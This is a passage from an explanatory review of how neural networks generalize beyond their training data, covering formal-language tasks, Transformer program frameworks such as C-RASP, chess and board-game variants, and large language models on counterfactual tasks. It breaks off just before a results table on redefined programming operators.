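| Task | Level | RNN | LSTM | RNN with stack | RNN with tape | Transformer |
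|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the first and last letters the same? | Regular | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Parity | Regular | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 | Regular | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| Reverse a string | Context-free | 62% | 61% | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 with brackets | Context-free | 41% | 59% | 96% | 95% | 33% |
| Duplicate a string | Context-sensitive | 50% | 58% | 53% | 100% | 53% |
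| Binary addition | Context-sensitive | 50% | 56% | 53% | 100% | 54% |
| Binary multiplication | Context-sensitive | 50% | 53% | 53% | 59% | 52% |
| Sort a string of five symbols | Context-sensitive | 28% | 99% | 78% | 71% | 92% |

The plain RNN passed all four regular tasks but none of the others. Adding a stack let it pass three of the four context-free tasks, and a tape let it pass four of the seven context-sensitive ones. Some failures had causes other than memory. Multiplication, for instance, takes more computing steps than any of these networks could perform.

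Delétang and colleagues also looked at how the networks used their memory. To reverse a string, the stack network added letters to the stack until the input ended and then removed them, as a textbook machine would. On the parity task, it did not use the stack.

The results show what each design can learn rather than what it usually learns. On binary addition, the tape network's best run scored 100%, but its average was 74%. It also got 180 runs per task, compared with 30 for the plain RNN. It could jump along the tape by exactly the length of the input, which is very useful for duplicating a string. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) points out that the designers built this move in.

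The amount of training data mattered too. The stack network failed to reverse longer strings if its training strings had fewer than 10 letters, probably because it memorized the short ones. So the same network can pass or fail the same task depending on the length of its training strings.

The results for recurrent networks fit earlier theory. *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages* (Ackerman and Cybenko, 2020) collects proofs about networks with limited precision and computing time. Under those limits, simple RNNs can recognize exactly the regular languages, LSTMs can also count, and Transformers miss some regular languages. Sorting a string made from five symbols requires only five counters, which explains how the LSTM could pass this context-sensitive task while failing to reverse a string.

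### Why parity is hard for a Transformer

The Transformer passed only two of the 15 tasks: sorting, and comparing the first and last letters. Delétang and colleagues tested it with four kinds of positional encodings, which mark each symbol's position, and without any. It failed the other 13 tasks under all five options.

Parity is difficult partly because attention computes averages. A head that gives every symbol equal weight obtains the fraction of b's, not their number. Changing one letter always reverses the parity, but it changes the fraction by 2.5 percentage points in a string of 40 letters and only 0.2 points in a string of 500. Deciding whether a string has more a's than b's is easier, because the network only has to compare the fraction with one half.

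Delétang and colleagues trained a Transformer to track a position on a circle of five places. It computed how frequent each move was, and its internal states for the five places moved closer together as the strings of moves got longer. It scored 62%, which is well above chance but too low to pass.

Counting wasn't reliable either. The Transformer's best run on sorting scored 92%, but the average was 36%. Still, the hierarchy doesn't explain why any run would sort well when every run fails at parity.

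### Ranking tasks by Transformer programs

One alternative is to rank tasks by how easily a Transformer could carry them out. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) does this with RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a Transformer. A RASP program has no loops, because a Transformer has a fixed number of layers. The paper's version, RASP-L, also bans most arithmetic on positions, so a program can move to the next symbol but can't calculate where the middle of the string is.

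Under the RASP-L conjecture, a Transformer is likely to generalize to longer strings if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough to rule out shorter programs that work only on the training strings.

They found short programs for four tasks: counting from one number to another, finding the most common symbol, sorting, and copying a string with no repeated symbols. Transformers generalized on all four. After training on counts of up to 50 numbers, for example, they were almost perfect on counts of 100. There was no simple program for addition, parity, or copying a string with repeated symbols, and Transformers generalized poorly on all three. On addition and parity, they did no better than chance on strings only five symbols longer than those in training.

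The more convincing evidence came from changing the tasks. Zhou and colleagues had the model write down the running parity after each 1 in the input, with markers to help it find its place, so that each step needed only a short program. Once training strings reached 40 symbols, every run was perfect on strings of 50. That is a smaller jump than Delétang and colleagues' 40 to 500, but the same kind of model had failed completely without the written steps. Written steps lowered accuracy on another task, finding the most common symbol, where Zhou and colleagues designed the steps to need a longer program than the original task. The conjecture had predicted this drop.

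They also compared RASP-L with a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the type of network. The task was to output 1 only if all 20 input digits were 1. In training, the last five digits were always 1, so the simplest polynomial that fitted the data didn't use them. In RASP-L, searching the whole input for a 0 is simpler than leaving out the last five digits. The Transformer scored 100% when the 0 was among those five digits, which RASP-L had predicted but the polynomial measure had not.

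The weakness of RASP-L is that it lacks a full formal definition. If nobody finds a short program for a task, that may only mean nobody has looked hard enough.

### Programs that count

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, made the idea more precise with C-RASP, in which a program can count earlier symbols and compare the counts. For example, this program recognizes aⁿbⁿ:

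- Count the a's and the b's.
- Count the a's that have a b somewhere before them.
- Accept the string if the first two counts are equal and the last is zero.

The language aⁿbⁿcⁿ is one level higher in the Chomsky hierarchy, but its C-RASP program needs only a few more lines. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can recognize parity. Roughly, a C-RASP program can compare a count with another count or a fixed number, but it can't divide by 2, and checking a count against every even number would take infinitely many lines.

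Huang and colleagues also studied an idealized learner that fits all short strings perfectly and prefers simple Transformers. They proved that if a suitable C-RASP program exists, this learner will handle strings twice as long as its training strings, provided the training strings are long enough. Ordinary training may not behave like this learner, so they tested the prediction on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages. They trained Transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and required them to get every step right on strings of up to 150.

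Among the regular languages, 13 had a C-RASP program and four provably had none. The Transformers generalized on the 13 and failed on the four. Huang and colleagues chose the network settings partly by performance on strings of up to 100 symbols, so the results on lengths 101 to 150 are the ones that did not influence that choice. LSTMs had done well on these languages in an earlier study, which suggests that C-RASP reflects a limit of Transformers rather than the difficulty of the languages.

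Another possible predictor is circuit complexity, which classifies tasks by the logic circuits that can solve them. The class AC⁰ covers circuits of fixed depth built from "and", "or" and "not" gates, while TC⁰ also allows gates that take a majority vote. Under common assumptions about precision, Transformers can compute only tasks in TC⁰, so one prediction is that they will fail on any task outside it. A stricter prediction is that they will fail on any task outside AC⁰. In the table below, "flip-flop" means deciding whether the last non-e letter in a string of a's, b's and e's is b.

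| Task | Chomsky level | In AC⁰ | In TC⁰ | C-RASP program | Transformers generalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Regular | No | Yes | No | No |
| Flip-flop | Regular | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| More a's than b's | Context-free | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Context-sensitive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ranking the tasks by Chomsky level gives almost the reverse of the observed order. Membership in AC⁰ gives the wrong prediction for flip-flop and for comparing a's with b's. TC⁰ contains all four tasks, so membership in it predicts none of the failures. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) likewise notes that tasks in TC⁰ vary widely in length generalization, and that C-RASP accounts for the variation.

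### A test on 125 languages

Until 2026, researchers had to find a C-RASP program, or prove that none exists, for each language separately. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, devised an algorithm that decides whether such a program exists for any given regular language. They tried it on 125 languages, training Transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed near-perfect well beyond the training range for languages with a program and fell quickly for those without one.

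Even similar languages can differ in whether they have a C-RASP program. One exists for the language whose strings are chains of the blocks ab and bbaa, but not for the language whose strings are chains of ab and aabb.

In the first language, b's outnumber a's by one both after an opening b and after bba, but the next letter must be b after the opening b and a after bba. A program can tell these cases apart by comparing the number of b's that arrived when the letters were level with the number that arrived when b's already led by one. The first count is one higher after the opening b, and the two are equal after bba. The second language poses a similar problem after a and after aab, but comparing the same counts for a's fails because every ab block also starts with an a when the letters are level, which adds to the first count but not the second.

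Every string in both languages has equal numbers of a's and b's, so a statistical shift measure based on string length and letter frequency would be unlikely to predict which language is harder to generalize on.

Yang and colleagues' selection procedure favored the Transformers. For each language, they chose the settings that worked best on the longest test strings, and they tried up to 1,000 random starting points to find five runs that were perfect on short strings. This makes the failures stronger evidence, but the successes show only what a Transformer can learn. The models had no positional encodings, so the results may not hold for other designs.

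C-RASP predicts whether generalization will eventually happen, but not how long the training strings must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate this length for C-RASP programs in general. Bounds exist for a restricted, low-precision version, but they grow exponentially. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account known and obtains a smaller, polynomial bound by measuring strings in compressed form.

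### Positions, repeated steps and newer recurrent networks

Positional encodings can change which tasks are possible. Suppose a string contains only a's and the task is to decide whether their number is even. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can do this without positional information, but a program that distinguishes odd positions from even ones can. That distinction doesn't help with ordinary parity, where b's can appear anywhere among the a's.

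The guarantees so far cover Transformers with no positional encodings or with a learned vector for each position. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C\*-RASP, whose guarantee can also cover a growing vocabulary, but only for the same two kinds of model. It is still an open question whether a new positional encoding could allow Transformers to generalize on parity.

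Step-by-step reasoning has a clearer effect, as Zhou and colleagues' parity experiment showed. It gets around the fixed number of layers by storing intermediate results in the text. A related approach runs the same layers repeatedly. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lets the number of repetitions depend on the problem and reports better length generalization than the baselines. The number of repetitions can itself cause failures if it always rises with input length during training. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* cites 2026 work in which breaking that link reduced failures.

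There is less evidence on newer recurrent networks. Mészáros and colleagues' rule-breaking experiment included Mamba and xLSTM, but its prompts were short, so it doesn't show where either network would stop generalizing to longer strings.

### Learning a grammar or fitting its samples

Passing a length test doesn't prove that a network has learned the grammar. Delétang and colleagues' 90% threshold would allow 50 mistakes in an output of 500 symbols. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023) point out in *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* that a network can have high accuracy and still fail completely. In aⁿbⁿ, the next symbol is predictable from the first b onwards. With n = 1,000, a network that always predicts another b gets 999 of these 1,000 predictions right, but it never predicts the end of the string.

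The BLISS benchmark requires near-perfect accuracy and gives credit for learning from less data. In one version, a network scores at least 2 if it trains on 500 strings and passes on 2,000, and at least 4 if it trains on 250 and passes on 4,000. The test strings start just above the longest training string, so if that is a¹⁷b¹⁷, a test of 2,000 strings runs from a¹⁸b¹⁸ to a²⁰¹⁷b²⁰¹⁷.

LSTMs can count in theory, but Lan and colleagues cite a study in which LSTMs trained on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100 began to accept incorrect strings at n = 256. The training objective may be one reason, since other researchers had shown that the weights a simpler recurrent network needs for exact counting are not an optimum of the usual loss functions.

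Lan and colleagues compared standard training with an objective that favours networks that have short descriptions and fit the data well. Networks trained with this objective generalized better from fewer examples, in some cases perhaps perfectly. In other cases they failed, possibly because the search didn't find the best network. A ranking based only on the task and the type of network would leave out the effect of the objective.

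### Human learners

People don't seem to find languages harder to learn at higher levels of the hierarchy. In *Does Formal Complexity Reflect Cognitive Complexity?*, Öttl, Jäger and Kaup (2015) played 30 people sequences of paired syllables, such as "del" and "dol". For one group, the second half of each sequence contained the partners of the syllables in the first half, in reverse order, which is a context-free pattern. The other group heard the partners in the original order, a mildly context-sensitive pattern that ranks higher in the hierarchy. Both groups learned to recognize their pattern, with no detectable difference between them.

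Some participants had checked only one pair of syllables, so the researchers ran another experiment with 40 people in which that shortcut would fail, and got the same result. Groups of 15 and 20 are too small to rule out a modest difference, but two earlier studies had found the higher-ranked pattern easier. By contrast, Delétang and colleagues' stack network scored 100% on reversing strings and 53% on duplicating them.

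In *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?* (2019), Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues taught 56 people four grammars from three levels of the Chomsky hierarchy. Participants performed above chance on all four, and recurrent networks matched their performance better than feed-forward networks did.

None of these sequences was longer than 12 items, however, and Öttl and colleagues' test sequences were no longer than those in the learning phase. The studies are good evidence that the hierarchy doesn't rank how hard short patterns are for people to learn, but they can't show where people would stop generalizing to longer ones. Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, warn that researchers in this field often confuse hierarchy with complexity.

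### Matching the ranking to the network

The Chomsky hierarchy and C-RASP each give wrong predictions when applied to the wrong network. C-RASP excludes parity, but the RNN and LSTM learned parity perfectly. The hierarchy puts parity at its lowest level and aⁿbⁿcⁿ two levels higher, but the Transformer failed on parity and Transformers succeed on aⁿbⁿcⁿ. On this evidence, a ranking of tasks usefully predicts generalization only when it reflects the operations the network can perform.

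Even a well-matched ranking is better at predicting failure than success. Transformers failed on languages without a C-RASP program, even after many attempts to find a successful run. When a network can in principle solve a task, the outcome still depends on the training range, the objective and sometimes the random starting point. The evidence comes mostly from small networks trained on one artificial task at a time. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) introduces a benchmark that groups tasks for large language models by Chomsky level. If C-RASP also predicts which tasks those models can solve without written steps, their results should differ widely between tasks at the same level.

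## Do models trained on a game adapt when the game changes?

A chess-playing Transformer still made legal moves at least 90% of the time on boards unlike any in its training data, but it often played much worse. Its agreement with a strong chess program fell furthest on boards where every piece moved as usual and the goal was the same, so the number of changed rules does not by itself explain the drop in quality. In another game, reversing only the goal made trained programs lose every time.

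### Training without extra queens

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, by Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, distinguishes rule extrapolation from strategy adaptation. Rule extrapolation means obeying the rules, as in the experiments on formal languages, and strategy adaptation means playing well.

The model was a Transformer with 270 million parameters, trained on about 525 million positions from games on Lichess, a free chess website. Each position was paired with the top move from Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and the network learned to copy that move. Its input was only the current position, and its output could be any of 1,968 moves, legal or not.

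A pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes another piece, usually a queen. Before training, the researchers removed all positions that only promotion can produce, such as those with two white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour. These made up less than 0.5% of the data. The remaining data could still include a promoted queen if the original one was gone, so promotion itself wasn't new to the model.

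The data and network design come from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). Its best model reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. That model estimated the value of each legal move and picked the best, so it could not play an illegal move. The copying model is a far weaker player, but it can play illegal moves, so its errors show how well it has learned the rules.

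### Legal moves and good moves

| Boards | Legal moves | Match Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-colour bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
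| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The rules the model had learned for how pieces move carried over well. On the puzzles with promoted pieces, it made four illegal moves in 1,000. Each time, it moved a piece that was shielding its own king from attack. Such a piece was on the board in 342 of the puzzles, so the model usually followed the rule against exposing its king.

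Agreement with Stockfish is harder to interpret because it depends on how many good moves a position has. Puzzles normally have only one, and on them promoted pieces lowered the model's score by less than three percentage points, which could be chance with 1,000 puzzles in each set. The much lower scores on game positions with extra pieces may therefore partly reflect positions with several winning moves, since a player with two queens can often win in more than one way.

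Starting positions also allow many reasonable moves. Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, and the researchers tested all 959 arrangements other than the standard one. The model advanced the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares in 72% of them, compared with 28% for Stockfish. The model matched Stockfish's move 22.7% of the time, while always advancing the d-pawn two squares would have matched it 15.6% of the time, so the model shows only a modest ability to adjust its first move to the arrangement. Its top-ten score of 88.8% is less impressive than it looks, because there are at most 20 legal first moves.

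### Too many knights

The most extreme boards have two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights. The pieces move normally, and White still has to checkmate the black king. Some of these boards could never occur in a real game, since fifteen knights would require thirteen promotions and White has only eight pawns.

By a rough count, these boards offer between 40 and 80 legal moves. A random legal move would match Stockfish's first choice about 1.6% of the time and fall in its top ten about 16% of the time. The model matched the first choice 2.0% of the time and picked a top-ten move 13.8% of the time, which is no better overall. What it had learned about how the pieces move still carried over, but what it had learned about good moves gave no measurable help.

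This is evidence that rule changes aren't the only changes that matter. A strategy can depend on regularities that no rule requires, such as how many knights a player usually has. But the test may exaggerate the failure, because White is so far ahead that many moves could win, some of them immediately, and Stockfish's list includes only ten. How often the model's move led to a forced checkmate would be a better measure of its play.

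### Chess960 and Horde

Playing whole games tests more than choosing a single move does. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár entered the model in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, with 100 games between each pair of players. They also let it play on Lichess.

| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Nothing | Starting order, with castling adapted to it | White's pieces and Black's goal |
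| Legal moves in the tournament | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Tournament place, out of six | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Tournament score | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Share of Lichess players rated lower | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |

Even a small share of illegal moves adds up over a game. If errors were independent, a player that makes legal moves 96% of the time, the rate in Horde, would attempt at least one illegal move in about four out of five 40-move games.

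In the tournament, the model did much worse at Chess960 than at standard chess, but its Lichess rating hardly changed. The researchers suggest that people rely on memorized openings and so also lose strength in Chess960, while Stockfish calculates as usual. However, the model's Lichess opponents also differed between the two games. People were its opponents in only 14% of its standard games but 57% of its Chess960 games, and its opponents' average rating was 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960. The tournament is better evidence of a real drop because the opponents stayed the same. Weak opening moves by the model can't explain that drop, since full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 tournament.

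Horde changes both the pieces and the goal of chess. White has 36 pawns and no king but still wins by checkmate, while Black has the usual pieces but wins by capturing everything White has. Because these changes apply to different sides, separating the results by colour helps a little to tell their effects apart.

The model won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its results table shows that 76 is the total for both colours. The researchers point to the better results as Black, but Black has an advantage in Horde and won 61% of games between the five Stockfish versions. The model also had no way to learn the new goal, because its weights were fixed and its input described only the board. Capturing pieces helps in ordinary chess too, so the model's old strategy happened to suit Black's new goal.

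### Is it just pattern matching?

In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) attributes much of the success of chess-trained language models to pattern matching, because a small model that can only do puzzles beats larger ones said to understand the game. Tang trained the small model, KinGPT, mainly on chess puzzles. KinGPT has only 25 million parameters, but it found a correct move in 85% of positions from 300 checkmate puzzles, compared with 28% for ChessGPT, which has 3 billion parameters.

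Another version of KinGPT, trained only on games that Stockfish played against weaker versions of itself, found a correct move in 2.2% of the puzzle positions, and only 28.3% of its moves were legal. Tang kept the rules the same, but the puzzles looked different from the positions in training.

But this version trained on only 54,681 positions instead of more than 13 million. It went through that set thousands of times, which encourages memorization. The 270-million-parameter model also learned from ordinary games, and it matched Stockfish's move on 70.5% of ordinary puzzles. A model can therefore learn puzzle skills from game positions if it has enough of them. Tang's experiment is a good reason to distrust a high score on one type of position, but it doesn't show that the larger model relied on memorization to handle the unfamiliar boards.

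Legality scores also depend on the choice of test positions. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models on lists of moves. Those with the most training data made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary games. They then built opponents that steered games towards positions where a model would break the rules. These opponents forced errors from every model, and one model that had seemed reliable failed much more often after random but legal openings. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports a similar weakness in general-purpose language models, where base models dropped to random-level play on unfamiliar positions.

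### Changing one rule at a time

Board games with many variants allow a cleaner test than Horde. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) trained programs through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program improves by playing against itself. They then tested each program on another variant without further training. The programs combine a neural network with a search through possible future moves. The search follows the new game's rules, so the programs can't make illegal moves and the test measures only how well they play.

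In each match, the transferred program played 300 games against one trained on the new variant. A score of 50% means the two programs were equally strong.

| Change | Score in one direction | Score in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the goal (Hex and Misère Hex, 11 × 11) | 0% | 0% |
| Line needed to win: 5 to 6, or 6 to 5 | 49.7% | 47.2% |
| Line needed to win: 3 to 4, or 4 to 3 | 5.7% | 19.3% |
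| Hex board: 11 × 11 to 13 × 13, or back | 100% | 0% |

In Hex, players win by placing pieces to connect opposite sides of the board. Misère Hex has the same legal moves, but the player who makes the connection loses, so a program trained on one version plays towards a loss in the other. This reversal is much more harmful than Black's new goal in Horde, where the old strategy still helps.

The line-length results show that one small rule change can have quite different effects. Going from five to six seems harmless, but draws count as half a win, so if longer lines are hard to complete, two very different players could draw most games and both score about 50%. The board-size results are also hard to interpret because all the programs trained for 20 hours, and those on larger boards completed fewer rounds of training in that time. A score of 100% may therefore reflect a weak opponent more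 than successful transfer.

How much a rule change affects good play also depends on how often the rule matters. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) made nine chess variants, each with one main rule change. They trained AlphaZero, a self-taught game program, from scratch on each variant, so they measured how good play changes rather than whether an old strategy transfers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between opening play in the variant and in ordinary chess was about 2.5 when stalemate counted as a win instead of a draw, and 24.2 when pawns could also move sideways.

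Allowing players to capture their own pieces added many legal moves, but the divergence was only 5.2 because AlphaZero rarely used them. Allowing pawns to move sideways changed the relative values of the pieces, with a knight falling from about three pawns in ordinary chess to 1.8. A model could follow the new rule perfectly and still make bad exchanges by using the old values. These variants would make a good graded set of tests for the chess Transformer. Making stalemate a win would change only the goal, while banning castling would change only the legal moves.

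A lower score on an altered game might just mean that the new version is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by making Atari video games easier. In Pong, for example, they made the opponent stand still after returning the ball. Earlier research had found that programs trained on Pong often used the opponent's position to work out where the ball was, so even this easier opponent could confuse them.

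Blüml and colleagues tested programs and about 130 people on 15 altered games. People's scores rose on 13 of the games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the programs that learned directly from screen images, lost more than half its performance on ten. Difficulty alone can't explain this contrast. But people could practise during their 15 minutes on the altered game, while the programs' weights stayed fixed, so the comparison doesn't isolate how well each had understood the original game. The changes also can't be ranked by difficulty because, as the researchers acknowledge, there is no standard scale for it.

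### Two rulebooks in one network

A network might cope with changed rules more easily if it had learned more than one set. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) studies how a single Transformer represents two related games. It defines a game by its starting position and its rules for legal moves and for updating the board. In ordinary Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the player's colour.

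| Variant | Starting position | Legal moves | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | Same | Same | Only the two outermost trapped discs flip |
| DelFlank | Discs spread out | Any empty square next to one of the player's discs | Trapped discs disappear |
| Iago | Same | Same | Same, but a different symbol stands for each square |

Some small Transformers trained on lists of random legal moves from one game, and others trained on an equal mix of lists from two games. No label identified the game. The two-game networks predicted legal moves almost as well as the single-game networks.

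The researchers tested whether these networks represent the board separately for each game. They found directions in the networks' internal activity that encode whose disc is on each square, then used the directions from one game to change the board encoded for the other. The networks' predictions changed nearly as reliably as when the directions came from the game being played, so the two games must share much of the board representation.

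Iago is a relabelled copy of Othello, like the relabelled addition table in the algebra example. Before rotation, the network's directions for Iago had a similarity of 0.03 to those for Othello, where 1 means identical. Rotating them raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions after the same treatment. The network had learned the same structure under both sets of symbols, but a network trained only on Othello still couldn't read Iago's symbols.

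When the rules conflict, a shared representation of the board is not enough, because the same list of moves can be legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but leave different discs on the board. Chawla and colleagues used this overlap to study how the network handles ambiguity. The overlap is large for NoMidFlip, and the network encoded information about both possible boards. Its representations diverged most for the squares where the two games' boards were most likely to differ.

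A small group of components in the fourth and fifth of the network's eight layers determined which rules it applied. Among moves legal in only one of the two games, Othello's normally received 48% of the probability. The researchers could raise that share to 68% or cut it to 1% by altering the components' activity.

DelFlank overlaps with Othello far less. Out of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19,500 would still be legal in Othello after five moves, and only about 19 after ten. When the researchers gave the network longer lists of moves that were legal in both games, it treated them as Othello. From the fifth layer, they could read the Othello board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Steering the network towards DelFlank in the second layer raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77%, so treating the moves as Othello in early layers had suppressed some of the information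 about the DelFlank board.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that the mechanism depends on how far the two sets of rules diverge. But DelFlank changes all three parts of the game, while NoMidFlip changes only one, and DelFlank also has less overlap. A variant with one changed part and very little overlap would help show which difference matters. Testing the two-game networks on a third, unseen variant would show whether learning two sets of rules makes it easier to adapt to another.

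## Do large language models cope when familiar rules are altered?

In tests since 2025, the best models follow altered rules almost as well as the usual ones on short tasks, but they still lose accuracy on long tasks. Weaker models often apply the usual rule anyway. In unfamiliar programming languages, success depends heavily on tools. The large drops in performance that made these tests well known date from 2023 and 2024, and no one seems to have fully rerun those experiments on current models.

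### Adding in base 10 and base 9

Developers of commercial models rarely disclose their training data, so experimenters can't tell whether a test falls outside it. Experimenters instead take a task that is common in ordinary text, change one of its rules and state the new rule in the prompt. The altered version is called a counterfactual task, and a model with a general method should do about as well on it as on the default version. The model may have seen the altered task before, as long as that task is less common than the default.

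The sum 48 + 35 has different answers in base 10 and base 9. In base 10, 8 + 5 is thirteen, so you write 3 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 is 8, and the answer is 83. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine. Thirteen is one nine and four, so you write 4 and carry 1, and the answer is 84. Only the value at which a column carries differs between the two methods. A model that answers 83 to the base-9 problem has used the default base-10 rule.

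This mistake doesn't show when every column adds up to less than nine, because the answer is then the same in both bases, as in 23 + 45 = 68. About 24% of the two-digit sums that can be written in base 9 are like this, so a model that ignored the new base would score about 24% on a random selection.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave four models 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. An early version of Claude scored 99.8% in base 10 and 0.2% in base 9, so the researchers seem to have left out sums with the same answer in both. The best model was GPT-4:

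| Base | Answer only | Working step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82% | 60% | 100% | 98% |
| 9 | 23% | 39% | 88% | 90% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 11 | 38% | 57% | 87% | 91% |
| 16 | 63% | 74% | 89% | 100% |

Worked examples closed the accuracy gap between base 10 and base 8 and narrowed it for the other bases, while longer numbers widened it. On four-digit sums without examples, GPT-4 scored 83% in base 10 but only 9% in bases 11 and 16.

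Addition was one of 11 tasks, and most of the others showed similar drops. GPT-4 correctly predicted the result of 74% of short Python programs, but only 25% in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In the card game SET, its accuracy fell from 100% to 61% when the researchers inverted the rule for one of the four features on the cards. Scores on the altered tasks were mostly above chance, and models that did well on a default task usually did better on its altered version. Wu and colleagues therefore conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist in one model.

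### Did the model understand the new rule?

The last column of the table shows a comprehension check, a much easier question that still depends on the altered rule. For addition, the model has to give the next whole number, such as 20 after 18 in base 9.

GPT-4 passed this check 90% of the time in base 9 while getting most of the sums wrong, so misunderstanding the instructions can't explain most of its errors. GPT-3.5 passed only 56% of the time in base 11, which makes its score of under 4% on the sums harder to interpret. Passing shows only that a model can apply the rule once. The model may still revert to the old rule partway through a longer calculation.

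### Are altered tasks simply harder?

People also find unfamiliar rules difficult. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 tend to be longer. They suggest that people could adapt with enough time, but they didn't test any human participants.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested 263 people and three GPT models on puzzles that ask the solver to change one string of letters in the same way as another. If abcd becomes abce, then ijkl should become ijkm. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols, and included the new alphabet in the prompt. If e and m swap places, abcd becomes abcm and ijkl becomes ijke.

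On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% and did about equally well with every alphabet. The models averaged between 35% and 49%, and their accuracy fell when the alphabet changed, especially with symbols. The contrast was weaker on puzzles with an added complication, such as a reversed string. People averaged 36% on those and did much worse when the puzzles used symbols.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a reordered alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to find each letter's place in an unfamiliar list. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to look up the positions, it did about as well as people. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could work out the pattern and that looking up positions was the obstacle. It also means that, without code, GPT-4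 had relied on knowing the ordinary alphabet.

Another way to answer the objection is to make the altered task easier. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made small changes to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, because the three counts always leave different remainders when divided by 3, and for all the chameleons to match, two of the counts would have to be zero. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons, so each can meet a yellow one, and then all the chameleons are maroon.

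Malek and colleagues also reworded 64 of the easy puzzles, for instance by turning the chameleons into football fans:

| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Most of these models did worse on the easy version, which extra difficulty can't explain. All nine models in this comparison improved when the wording no longer resembled the famous puzzle, which suggests that they had been recalling its solution. Rewording helped o3 least, raising its score by five points, or about three puzzles. But on all 97 puzzles, o3's score still fell from 88% to 74%. There seems to be no rerun with newer models.

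### Redefined operators

Programming languages are well suited to testing altered rules because researchers can define the meaning of every symbol exactly. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models a small C-like language with a full list of its rules. The models had to predict the final values of a program's variables. In one altered version, operators swapped meanings, so that + meant subtraction and − meant addition. In another, symbols from a rare ancient script replaced the usual operators and keywords.

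Both versions require the model to look up meanings, but only the swapped one conflicts with what it already knows. The difference between them therefore helps to separate the pull of the old meanings from the extra work. These are the results for some of the models on short programs written by people, with a median of 19 lines:
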